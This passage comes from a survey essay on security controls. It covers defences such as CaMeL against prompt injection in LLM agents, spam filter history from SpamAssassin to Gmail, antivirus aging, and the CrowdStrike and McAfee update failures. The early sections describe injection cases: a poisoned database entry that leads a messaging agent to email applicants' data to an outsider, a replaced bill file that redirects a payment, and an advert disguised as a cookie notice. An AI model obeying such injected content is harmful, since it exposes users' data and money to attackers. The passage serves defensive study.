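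Results on wider sets of tasks are similar. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31% of tasks. All three teams were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own, so they had little incentive to make it perform well, but their figures agree closely enough to suggest that CaMeL does reduce the number of tasks completed.

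Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks it to pay a bill, the account number comes from an untrusted file, so a strict policy blocks the payment. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can declare in advance, as part of its plan, that it will trust certain data. It completed 75% of tasks, compared with 67% for CaMeL without policies using the same model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about where data comes from can't distinguish the real bill from the false one, because both come from the same file.

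### Gaps at the edges of the guarantee

A restriction is complete only if the software enforces it everywhere. Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to leak despite CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. Anyone who sees that the variable hasn't changed can infer that the balance is high, but CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program changes it. Anderson's third condition is meant to prevent this sort of error. Garby and colleagues therefore wrote their own interpreter and proved its security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

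Connecting several protected agents can also undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. A malicious entry in the database could therefore make the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

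Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it on its own, and never with the separate channels. Attackers who knew about the gap could have targeted it, so the 0.2% figure may understate the risk.

Other researchers check actions before the agent takes them. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents write their actions in a version of the programming language Scala. The compiler, which checks a program before it runs, rejects code that could send secret data somewhere it shouldn't go. They report no significant loss in task performance, so how much restrictions reduce performance may depend a good deal on the design.

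Some policies concern a whole task rather than a single action. For example, a security team might require an agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. CaMeL checks each tool call separately and has no natural way to express such a requirement. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the agent's plan into a mathematical model and checks every path through it before the agent starts. The model simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

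Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to restrict, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a model writes a plan with many branches before it sees the screen. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that a step for closing such notices led to a malicious site.

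### Where restriction stops

Someone has to write the policies, and in *Bounded Agents* (2026) each group of AgentDojo tasks needed its own classification of actions and its own restrictions on combining them. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's limitations. They also warn that users may tire of approval requests and start approving them all without reading them. The monitor then still works as designed, but the decision rests with a user whom an attacker can deceive.

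A complete rule may also be too crude to separate attacks from legitimate tasks. *Agent-Sentry* gives the example of a person named Lily whom an agent sometimes has good reason to contact. If an attacker tries to make the agent contact her for a bad reason, a list of permitted recipients must either include her and let the attack through, or leave her out and block the legitimate tasks.

A policy of this kind can be a continually updated guardrail even if the monitor's code stays the same for years, because staff may edit the list every week. Attackers have little influence over these edits, as with a word list that follows company policy, because staff make them when legitimate work requires it. An attacker could still trick an employee into adding an address.

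None of this stops a chatbot from giving harmful information to the person who asked for it. The user's request is the trusted instruction, the answer goes to the user, and the model doesn't need to send an email or open a file. An operator could limit the chatbot to approved templates, but the chatbot would lose most of its value. A rule that blocked only harmful answers would have to distinguish them by their meaning.

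## Spam filtering: written rules and filters that keep learning

Like chatbot guardrails, spam filters have to judge text by its meaning, and people have been building spam filters for much longer. Some wrote rules, others trained classifiers, and large providers now do both. Researchers kept archives of old spam, so they could measure how long a rule kept working after spammers had a chance to read it.

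### Rules that add up points

SpamAssassin is an open-source filter whose rules look for signs of spam in a message's text and headers, the technical lines that record its route. Each rule has a score, and the filter adds up the scores of the rules that match (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010, *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). If the total is above a threshold, usually 5.0, the filter treats the message as spam.

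Safari Books Online's *Sample Rules* lists some scores from version 2.63, including those for Razor and Pyzor, two shared databases for recognising spam that other people have already received. With all the filter's features switched on, a message gained 1.511 points if it was listed in Razor and 3.451 if it was listed in Pyzor. A message that matched only these two rules scored 4.962 and passed the filter. If Razor's confidence score was also above 50%, another rule raised the total by 0.056 to 5.018, and the filter marked the message as spam.

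Apache SpamAssassin, a standard example of a written filter, also has a learned part, because software sets the scores for the rules people write. Its *How are the scores assigned?* describes using a perceptron, a simple neural network, to search for scores that keep both false positives and false negatives low.

SpamAssassin's rules and scores are public. A spammer can install the program, run a draft through it, see which rules the draft matched, and edit it until the total score falls below 5. Ordinary marketers did much the same, and ClickZ's *Understand SpamAssassin for Better Delivery Rates* described how to test email before sending it. A spammer who tests drafts this way has the same advantages as an attacker who downloads a guard model.

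The developers thought hiding the rules would help only to a degree. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* reports that AOL kept one of its filtering systems secret, but spammers apparently learned to evade it by trial and error, possibly using test accounts. Publishing a rule also lets other people find its faults, which are common even in rules that look excellent on one person's mail.

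It is less clear how quickly a rule loses effectiveness once it is public. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, Loren Wilton wrote that a rule posted on the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours. But rules that anyone could download from the project's website didn't lose effectiveness in the same way. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (Mason, 2005) tracked a rule that matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. The rule held steady for four months in the public code repository, declined slowly after its official release in September 2004, and was still catching a good portion of spam the following May.

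Neither account is conclusive, since Wilton gave no data and Mason picked his rule to show that some rules last. But they may have been describing different kinds of rule. Mason's rule matched a quirk in how spamming software formatted messages, and he suspected that many spammers used pirated copies and couldn't get updates. A rule that matches wording is easier to evade, because a spammer can reword a sentence in minutes.

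### What became of old rules

In 2006, Pu and Webb used SpamAssassin's rules to study how spam had changed over three years. Each rule detects one technique, so the monthly share of spam matching a rule shows how popular that technique was. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* reports that of the 495 techniques Pu and Webb tracked, 236 (48%) had died out or nearly so, 64 (13%) persisted to the end of the period, and 195 (39%) varied too much to fit either pattern.

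Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of techniques as extinct and 31% as persistent. The figures from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact method. Irwin and Friedman also counted techniques that had been absent all along as extinct, which probably inflated the 51% figure. Still, both studies suggest that many rules of that period became useless within a few years, while a substantial minority did not.

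It is harder to show that filters made spammers abandon techniques. Pu and Webb thought filters had ended the use of tricks that hid words from them with HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against these tricks first appeared in 2004, and took this as support for that view. But the decline began at the end of 2003, so those rules can't have started it, although other filters might have. Another technique, putting illegal characters in the subject line, became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect it, rising from about 1% of spam to 5%.

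Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. They sorted the messages into four groups and reported how much of each group every release detected. Combining those figures gives the approximate share of the whole archive that each release would have caught:

| Year of release | Share of archived spam detected |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 30% |
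| 2003 | 39% |
| 2004 | 35% |
| 2005 | 44% |
| 2007 | 80% |
| 2009 | 87% |

These figures make old releases look somewhat worse than they were. The test left out blacklists and other outside information, and the people who wrote the 2009 rules had been able to study most of the spam in the archive. The test also included no legitimate mail, so it did not measure false positives. But it does show that people can keep a filter useful by rewriting its rules, without replacing them with a learned classifier.

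Some updates also missed spam that earlier releases had caught. The 2004 release dropped 315 rules and added 187, and it caught slightly less of the archive than its predecessor. In one group, which made up 11% of the spam, the 2007 release caught a third of the messages and the 2009 release caught almost none. Old kinds of spam persist because some spammers keep using old software. More than 15% of the spam sent in 2010 matched more rules in the 2007 release than in any other. Guerra and colleagues suggested running old and new filters together, because a filter that adapts only to the latest spam may let older kinds back in.

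SpamAssassin's developers also tried to update the rules faster. Mason argued that publishing new rules quickly was the best answer to spammers who read them, and the project built a tool to distribute the updates. Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset* describes a system that automatically extracted rules from spam sent to trap addresses and updated them every four hours. The project has since discontinued that system.

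### Graham's filter and its personal vocabulary

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam-filtering rules before he tried having software learn them. One rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives.

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed letting a program find the telling words itself. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it calculated a spam probability for each word:

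*p = b / (b + 2g)*

Here *b* is the number of times the word occurs in spam divided by the number of spam messages, and *g* is the same ratio for legitimate mail. Graham doubled *g* to reduce false positives. He kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and ignored words that had occurred only a few times.

For each new message, the filter takes the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

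*P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]*

The filter classifies a message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message with both words and no other evidence, the first product is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603 and the second is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so *P* is 0.9603 / 0.9606, or about 0.9997.

Innocent words count just as much. Graham often received mail about programming, so "perl" and "python", the names of two programming languages, each had a probability of 0.01 in his filter. A filter that has never met a word gives it 0.4. If another user's filter has the same probabilities for "sex" and "sexy" but has never met the programming words, the two filters reach opposite verdicts:

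| Words in the message | Graham's filter | The other user's filter |
|---|---|---|
| "sex", "sexy" | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| "sex", "sexy", "perl", "python" | 25% | 99.93% |

Graham called such a word "effectively a kind of password" for sending him mail. He wanted every user to train a filter on their own messages, partly because a spammer who got past one filter could not count on getting past the rest.

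Personal training works somewhat like a key, because spammers don't know each user's vocabulary and a gap in one filter may not exist in another. But users can't change their vocabulary at will, as an army can change its key from GAH to DOG. Personal training also leaves gaps that many filters share, because words such as "though" and "tonight" are rare in spam and common in almost everyone's mail. The added-word attacks that Lowd and Meek tested worked partly because spammers could find such words from public word counts.

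Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and produced no false positives. He had tested it on one person's mail and tuned some of its settings by trial and error, so other users might not have done as well. A year later, in *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003), he reported catching over 99.7% of spam, although spammers had begun designing messages to beat filters like his.

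Many of the spammers' tricks made spam easier to catch. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, while the misspelling "V1agra" had 0.9998 because it rarely appears in legitimate messages. A written rule against the correct spelling would have missed the misspelling until somebody added it. Graham's filter learned it from the next batch of spam, but the same kind of learning let attackers poison SpamBayes.

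He thought the only trick likely to work was rewriting the whole message in less spammy language. He wrote that software couldn't do this for spammers because "it would take AI", but language models can now do it cheaply. His other argument still has some force: a message without a sales pitch sells less, and it usually still needs a link, which a filter can check.

### A filter that expects a disguise

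Graham's filter learns a trick only after spammers have used it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to build a filter that accounts for tricks before spammers use them. They treated filtering as a game in which the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added to disguise it. The filter gains 1 point for each message it classifies correctly, loses 1 point for each spam message it misses, and loses at least 10 points for each legitimate message it blocks.

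The game starts with an ordinary filter that learns from word frequencies. The spammer works out the cheapest words to add to get each message past it, and sends the message unaltered if the disguise would cost more than it earns. The filter then reverses this calculation by finding, for each message that arrives, the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it, and adding their probabilities together.

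Suppose a combination of words occurs naturally in ten legitimate messages and one spam message. An ordinary filter would let it through, because the odds are 10 to 1 that it is legitimate. But if spammers would rewrite 500 other spam messages to match it, the odds become about 50 to 1 that it is spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message cost 10 points:

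| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter blocked no legitimate mail when the spammer added words and one legitimate message when the spammer used synonyms.

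These results depend on the filter predicting the spammer's behavior correctly. Each side knew what the other stood to gain and lose, and the spammer also knew the original filter's probabilities, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. The spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. The method's formula also assumes that a spammer will always disguise a message whenever doing so is worthwhile, so it gives an undisguised copy of that message zero probability of being spam and could let it through.

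When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, it never settled. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam, and the spammer switched to others. Once the old words had disappeared from spam, the filter went back to treating them as innocent, and the spammer used them again. Wilton had similarly noticed that a published rule sometimes regained part of its effectiveness against real mail after a few months. Retraining a filter only on recent mail can make it forget older attacks that still work.

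### How Gmail filters mail now

Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). According to Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, its filters learn when users mark a message as spam or show that they want a sender's mail. The filters also use the sender's internet address and domain (the part of an email address after the @) and check whether bulk senders have proved who they are.

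Google has replaced some of its spam filter's learned components as well as retraining them. Google (2023) reported that RETVec, a new component that turns text into numbers for the spam classifier, raised the detection rate by 38% over the baseline and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. In 2024, Google added a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Wen writes that it blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user reports each day. With this model and other new features in place, users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier.

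Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At those rates, up to about 15 million would still get through each day, or roughly one for every 170 users. A system that already stops 99.9% can't improve its overall detection rate by 38% or 20%, so Google must have measured those gains against something narrower, perhaps a single classifier. Kumaran gives no false positive rate alongside the 99.9% figure.

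Alongside these changing classifiers, Gmail has requirements that change little from month to month. The main one is sender authentication, which uses three public standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature using the domain owner's published public key. With DMARC, the receiver checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one verified by SPF or DKIM, and the owner publishes a policy saying how receivers should handle messages that fail.

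Unlike a word list, DKIM has a secret key that its owner can replace if it leaks. But a DKIM signature shows only which domain a message came from, and spammers can register their own domain and sign everything they send. Signatures still help Gmail, because the spammers' domain builds up a bad reputation that other senders don't share.

Bulk senders, who send close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, have further obligations. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* asks them to keep the share of mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Their marketing messages must offer a one-click way to unsubscribe. Gmail can slow down or reject mail that breaks the authentication rules, or send it to the spam folder, and it began stricter enforcement in November 2025.

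Google publishes all these limits and tells senders which requirement a rejected message failed. Disclosing the same details about a word list would help spammers find its gaps. Here it does little harm, since a sender can't fix a missing signature by rewording the message, and staying under the complaint limit depends on what recipients do.

The requirements have changed how people send mail. Kumaran reports that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays later figures from Google, including a 65% reduction after the bulk-sender rules and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. These figures measure compliance, though, and some of the spam may have come back with valid signatures.

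Stable rules can also fail suddenly when an assumption behind them stops being true. Mike Hearn, who used to work on Gmail's defences against abuse, gives an example in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014). Gmail relied heavily on the principle that friends don't send each other spam, until attackers hijacked accounts in large numbers and used them to spam the owners' friends. Authentication wouldn't have caught those messages, because they came from the friends' own accounts.

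### How much of the success came from learning

Google's figures don't separate the effect of learning from the effects of everything else Gmail does. Graham's experience is evidence that learning helps, since his program soon did better than the rules he had spent six months writing. But SpamAssassin improved a great deal through written updates, and Gmail has advantages that neither Graham nor SpamAssassin's developers had.

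Google runs its spam filter centrally, so it can change the filter for every user at once, whereas SpamAssassin's developers had to wait for thousands of operators to install new rules. Hearn made the same point about WhatsApp, writing that central control makes everything easier "because you can change anything at any time" (quoted in Muffett, *More evidence of how the #DigitalMarketsAct demand for #Interoperability will turn #EndToEndEncryption*). But a shared classifier loses some of the variety that made Graham's personal filters hard to attack.

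Central control also lets a few users' reports protect everyone else. If a spammer sends a million copies of a message that the classifier misses, one recipient in 1,000 reports it, and Gmail blocks it after 20 reports, about 20,000 copies get through. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million, so the spammer can expect at most 0.3 replies instead of 15. A filter on one person's computer may receive only one copy and has to judge it without any reports. Graham saw this weakness in 2003 and suggested that filters share lists of the sites that spam advertised.

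Learning from complaints works only because one missed spam message does little harm. Graham thought that losing a legitimate email was about ten times worse for most users than receiving a spam message, so an operator can let doubtful messages through and wait for complaints. Earlier complaints can't help stop a forged invoice written for one company's accountant, because nobody else receives it.

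## Antivirus: signatures, frozen models and faulty updates

A spam filter's operators can wait for users to report missed messages, but one malicious program that gets past an antivirus product may lock a company's files before anyone reports it. Antivirus vendors therefore try to update quickly. Their products have extensive control over the machines they protect, so a faulty update can do much more damage than a bad spam rule.

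### What a signature matches

The simplest signature is a hash, a short string calculated from all the bytes in a file. It almost never matches a harmless file by accident, but an attacker can change the malware's hash by changing one byte. Analysts therefore also write signatures that match distinctive fragments of a file, often in a rule language called YARA. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) gives as an example a joke rule for a "Time-Wasting Virus". The rule lists three strings, including "I'll fix it later" and "Just one more coffee", and matches any file that contains at least one of them.

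A signature can keep detecting the malware it describes for years, but it won't detect a new family that shares none of its strings. Vendors therefore keep adding signatures and repairing old ones. Public collections often aren't maintained this way. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues examined 1,853 public collections on GitHub and found 8.4 million signature rules, of which only about 94,400 were distinct. The median collection had not changed in 782 days, and rules typically reached other collections 4.2 years after they first appeared. If the original author corrects a rule, the copies keep the error. One shared rule, which looks for text in a common encoding, produced 1,337 false positives in their tests.

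Malware can also change its own form. Some programs encrypt most of their code differently in each copy, and others rearrange their instructions without changing what they do. A signature for one copy may then miss the next. Vendors responded with several additions:

- Heuristics look for suspicious traits, such as a program that unpacks hidden code when it starts.
- Behaviour monitoring watches what a program does, so it may notice one that encrypts thousands of documents in a minute, whatever its code looks like.
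- Cloud lookups send a file or its hash to the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change a verdict for every customer at once.

Cohen's argument about virus detectors implies that none of these can judge every program correctly. But they make an attacker's work harder, because changing what a program has to do is harder than changing its bytes.

### How long new malware goes undetected

In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian proposed moving detection from personal computers to a network service that checks each file with several antivirus products. They had tested 12 products on 7,220 malware samples, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers develop next-generation antivirus system*. Dark Reading's *Antivirus Software Heads for the Clouds* reports that detection rates were as low as 35% for the most recent threats and the average window of vulnerability was more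 than 48 days.

An average like this is a poor measure of the delay for a typical sample. If a product detects nine samples on the day they appear and the tenth after 480 days, the average delay is 48 days. The figures are also old, and today's products rely much more on learned models and cloud lookups.

A more recent dataset, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), shows that long delays still happen. The researchers collected files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They found 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. When VirusTotal rescanned them at least 30 days later, enough products detected them for the researchers to label them malicious. Combining many products, as CloudAV proposed, therefore doesn't close the gaps that all of them share.

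These 6,315 files don't give a failure rate, because the researchers gathered as many as they could, and the products may have caught some of them well before the second scan. The delays could also be longer than they look. *Trouble With Time* (2026) cites older work in which other antivirus vendors had seen a sample up to 100 days before it appeared on VirusTotal.

*Trident* (2026) describes research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and modify them until no product raises an alarm, so that the malware will go undetected on its first day. Spammers can gain the same advantage by running drafts through SpamAssassin, but submitting a draft to a public scanner may also give vendors a copy.

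How soon analysts write a signature depends a good deal on how much attention the malware attracts. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues measured the time from a family's public disclosure to the first public YARA rule for it:

| Malware family | Days until the first public rule |
|---|---|
| WannaCry | 0 |
| Sunburst | 2 |
| BlackCat | 79 |
| Emotet | 1,236 |
| AgentTesla | 1,476 |
| QakBot | 4,589 |

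WannaCry locked its victims' files and demanded money, so it was hard to overlook. QakBot quietly stole banking details at first, and later installed other malware on the machines it infected. The 12-year delay shows that a system that relies on people to notice attacks and write rules can neglect the attacks that are hardest to notice. Antivirus customers may still have had some protection from QakBot during that time, because vendors keep most of their signatures private.

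### Learned detectors also age

A learned detector can recognise malware that nobody has written a signature for. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), a comparison of commercial products, found that tools based on machine learning were much better than signature-based tools at detecting about 1,000 malicious programs that nobody had seen before. They weren't better on the full test, where all four learned tools and one signature-based tool detected about 45% of the malware, while another signature-based tool detected nearly 65%.

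*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed why many published results exaggerated how well a model can detect new malware without updates. Researchers often mixed files from several years and split them at random into training and test sets. A classifier could then train on a malware family from 2016 and be tested on its relatives from 2015, which is impossible in real use.

Their own test required all training apps to be older than the test apps, harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period, and the share of malware to be realistic, which they put at about 10% for Android. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, trained on the first year and tested on each month of the next two years.

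They scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

A classifier with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.48 has an F1 of about 0.59. Two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when apps were split randomly into training and test sets. The scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when the test apps were newer than the training apps.

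To compare ways of slowing this decline, Pendlebury and colleagues calculated the area under each classifier's monthly F1 curve, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. For three months with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.7. The classifiers that they updated retrained every month, either on all the new apps or on the ones whose verdicts were least certain:

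| New apps labelled each month | Total labelled in two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

A small amount of updating helps a lot. The paper cites an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling every app would take 900 days, longer than the two years in which they appeared, while labelling 1% would take nine. However, an adaptive attacker can exploit a method that selects only uncertain cases for labelling, because it is unlikely to select malware that the classifier confidently classifies as harmless.

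Even with full retraining, MaMaDroid scored 0.679, so updating can't make up for a poor choice of features. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

A test over a longer period also found a steep decline. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The results for the best performer on the early apps were:

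| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The classifier missed far more malware but flagged fewer harmless apps, so an operator who relied on complaints about false positives would have had no warning of the decline. Scores recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022 before falling again.

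Frozen models seem to lose less accuracy on Windows, at least over shorter periods. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on a year of files, and it detected 94.5% of the malware from the following 12 weeks while flagging 1% of harmless files. It did much worse on malware that all the antivirus products had initially missed. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model trained on three months of Windows files detected 96.2% of the malware in the last two months of a 14-month collection. Monthly retraining raised this to 99.5%, so the frozen model missed more than seven times as much malware as the retrained one.

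The average also hid problems in that experiment. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total, and in some months the frozen model caught as little as 70% of it. The model's designers had set a threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in one month it flagged 0.62%. An operator of this model would have seen the false positives rise, unlike an operator of the Android classifier.

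Detectors built on large language models may age more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) describes an agent that runs Android apps and judges their behaviour. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older learned detector fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. But the language model had probably been trained on text written after those apps appeared, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would handle apps newer than its training data. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found that a broadly similar frozen detector held up for nine months, but that period was also covered by its language models' training data. The detector caught only about 55% of malware from another source until its threshold was adjusted.

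Retraining on a fixed schedule may be wasteful if malware changes in bursts. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested software that compares each new batch of files with earlier ones and retrains the classifier only when the new batch differs enough. In 400 experiments, this was nearly as accurate as retraining at regular intervals and needed fewer retrainings.

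Most of these studies measured how malware changed over time, not how attackers responded to one particular model. An attacker who studies a model can do damage much sooner than those changes do. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) reports that in 2019 researchers found simple changes that made most known malware look harmless to Cylance's neural-network antivirus. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and corrected its cloud-based scoring within days.

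### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Affected customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. The update contained rules that people had written, not a new learned model.

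CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each machine. The company updated it in two ways. New versions, which included code and learned models, went through a slow process of testing and staged release. Between these releases, CrowdStrike could send out "Rapid Response Content", a set of pattern-matching rules for suspicious behaviour, to deal with new attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rules caused the crash:

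1. In February 2024, a new sensor version introduced a template for rules about how programs on a machine communicate. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input. The sensor therefore never needed to read the missing value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there, and they worked.
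3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st input. A program called the Content Validator checked them against the template's definition. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it approved both.
4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value and read past the end of its list, because the code had no check to prevent this. The sensor works inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine.

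The mistake had been in the sensor for almost five months before the new rule exposed it. Freezing the rules would have avoided the crash, but so would running the new rule on an ordinary Windows machine before releasing it.

CrowdStrike treated the rules as data, so it didn't do that. The *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on the template's stress test in March, the Content Validator and the success of earlier rules. Sensor versions went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but none of this applied to the rules. A customer with an older sensor version still received them on the same day if that version had the new template.

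The lighter process made some sense, since the rules were meant to counter attacks quickly and couldn't add code to the sensor. But data can crash a program that reads it incorrectly, and the tests had used only data that didn't trigger the fault.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many that had already crashed needed repair by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

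### McAfee's 2010 update

McAfee had a similar failure on 21 April 2010, when it released a set of virus definitions numbered 5958. One signature, intended for the virus W32/Wecorl.a, also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that the antivirus program quarantined the file on machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3, and the machines shut down.

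McAfee's signature produced a false positive, whereas CrowdStrike's rule crashed the program reading it. In both cases, though, the tests differed from real use in a way that hid the fault. According to 404 Tech Support, a blog that relayed McAfee's explanation, an engineer had changed the test environment to match one customer's systems, and nobody had restored the standard one. The tests therefore didn't show what the signature would do to an ordinary copy of Windows XP Service Pack 3.

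DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that McAfee's central management tool, which automated companies' updates, appeared to have spread the bad definitions more quickly. The tool couldn't undo them, because the affected machines lost their network connections.

### What safer releases cost in speed

After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike added tests for every new rule and fixed the missing check in the sensor. It also changed how it releases rules, on the assumption that some faults will get through any test. The new measures all reduce the damage from a bad update, but most of them also delay good ones:

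| Measure | How it limits a fault | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Canary machines | A small group runs the update first | Everyone else waits while the vendor watches the group |
| Staged release | The update goes to larger and larger groups | The last group waits through every stage |
| Rollback | The vendor returns machines to the previous version | Machines lose the update's new protection until a corrected version arrives |
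| Customer control | Customers choose when and where to install | Cautious customers stay exposed to new attacks for longer |

Suppose a vendor with ten million customers' machines releases each update in stages, first to 10,000 machines and then, at hourly intervals, to 100,000, a million and all of them. If a faulty update crashes every machine as soon as it arrives, the vendor can stop after the first 10,000. If one update in 10,000 is this bad, the staged release causes an average of one crash per update, compared with 1,000 if the vendor releases to everyone immediately.

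With staging, nine million machines get each good update three hours late. If new malware is infecting one unprotected machine in 100,000 every hour, the delays allow about 290 extra infections. Staging then looks worthwhile unless an infection does more than three times as much harm as a crash. If the malware spreads ten times as fast, the delays allow about 2,900 infections, and releasing to everyone at once may be better. Most updates don't concern an outbreak that fast, so a vendor could reserve immediate release for the few that do. It would need to test those especially well, because no early group would reveal a fault first.

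A staged release could also help attackers. An attacker with a machine in the first group can check whether the new rules detect their malware and, if so, start changing it before most customers have the update. A few hours may not be long enough for this, but several weeks probably would be.

Canary machines expose a faulty update only if they resemble the machines it would affect. A few ordinary Windows machines would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's fault quickly, because the sensor crashed the next time it applied the new rules. Exposing McAfee's fault would have required machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3. A false positive on a program that only one company uses might not appear until the last stage of the rollout.

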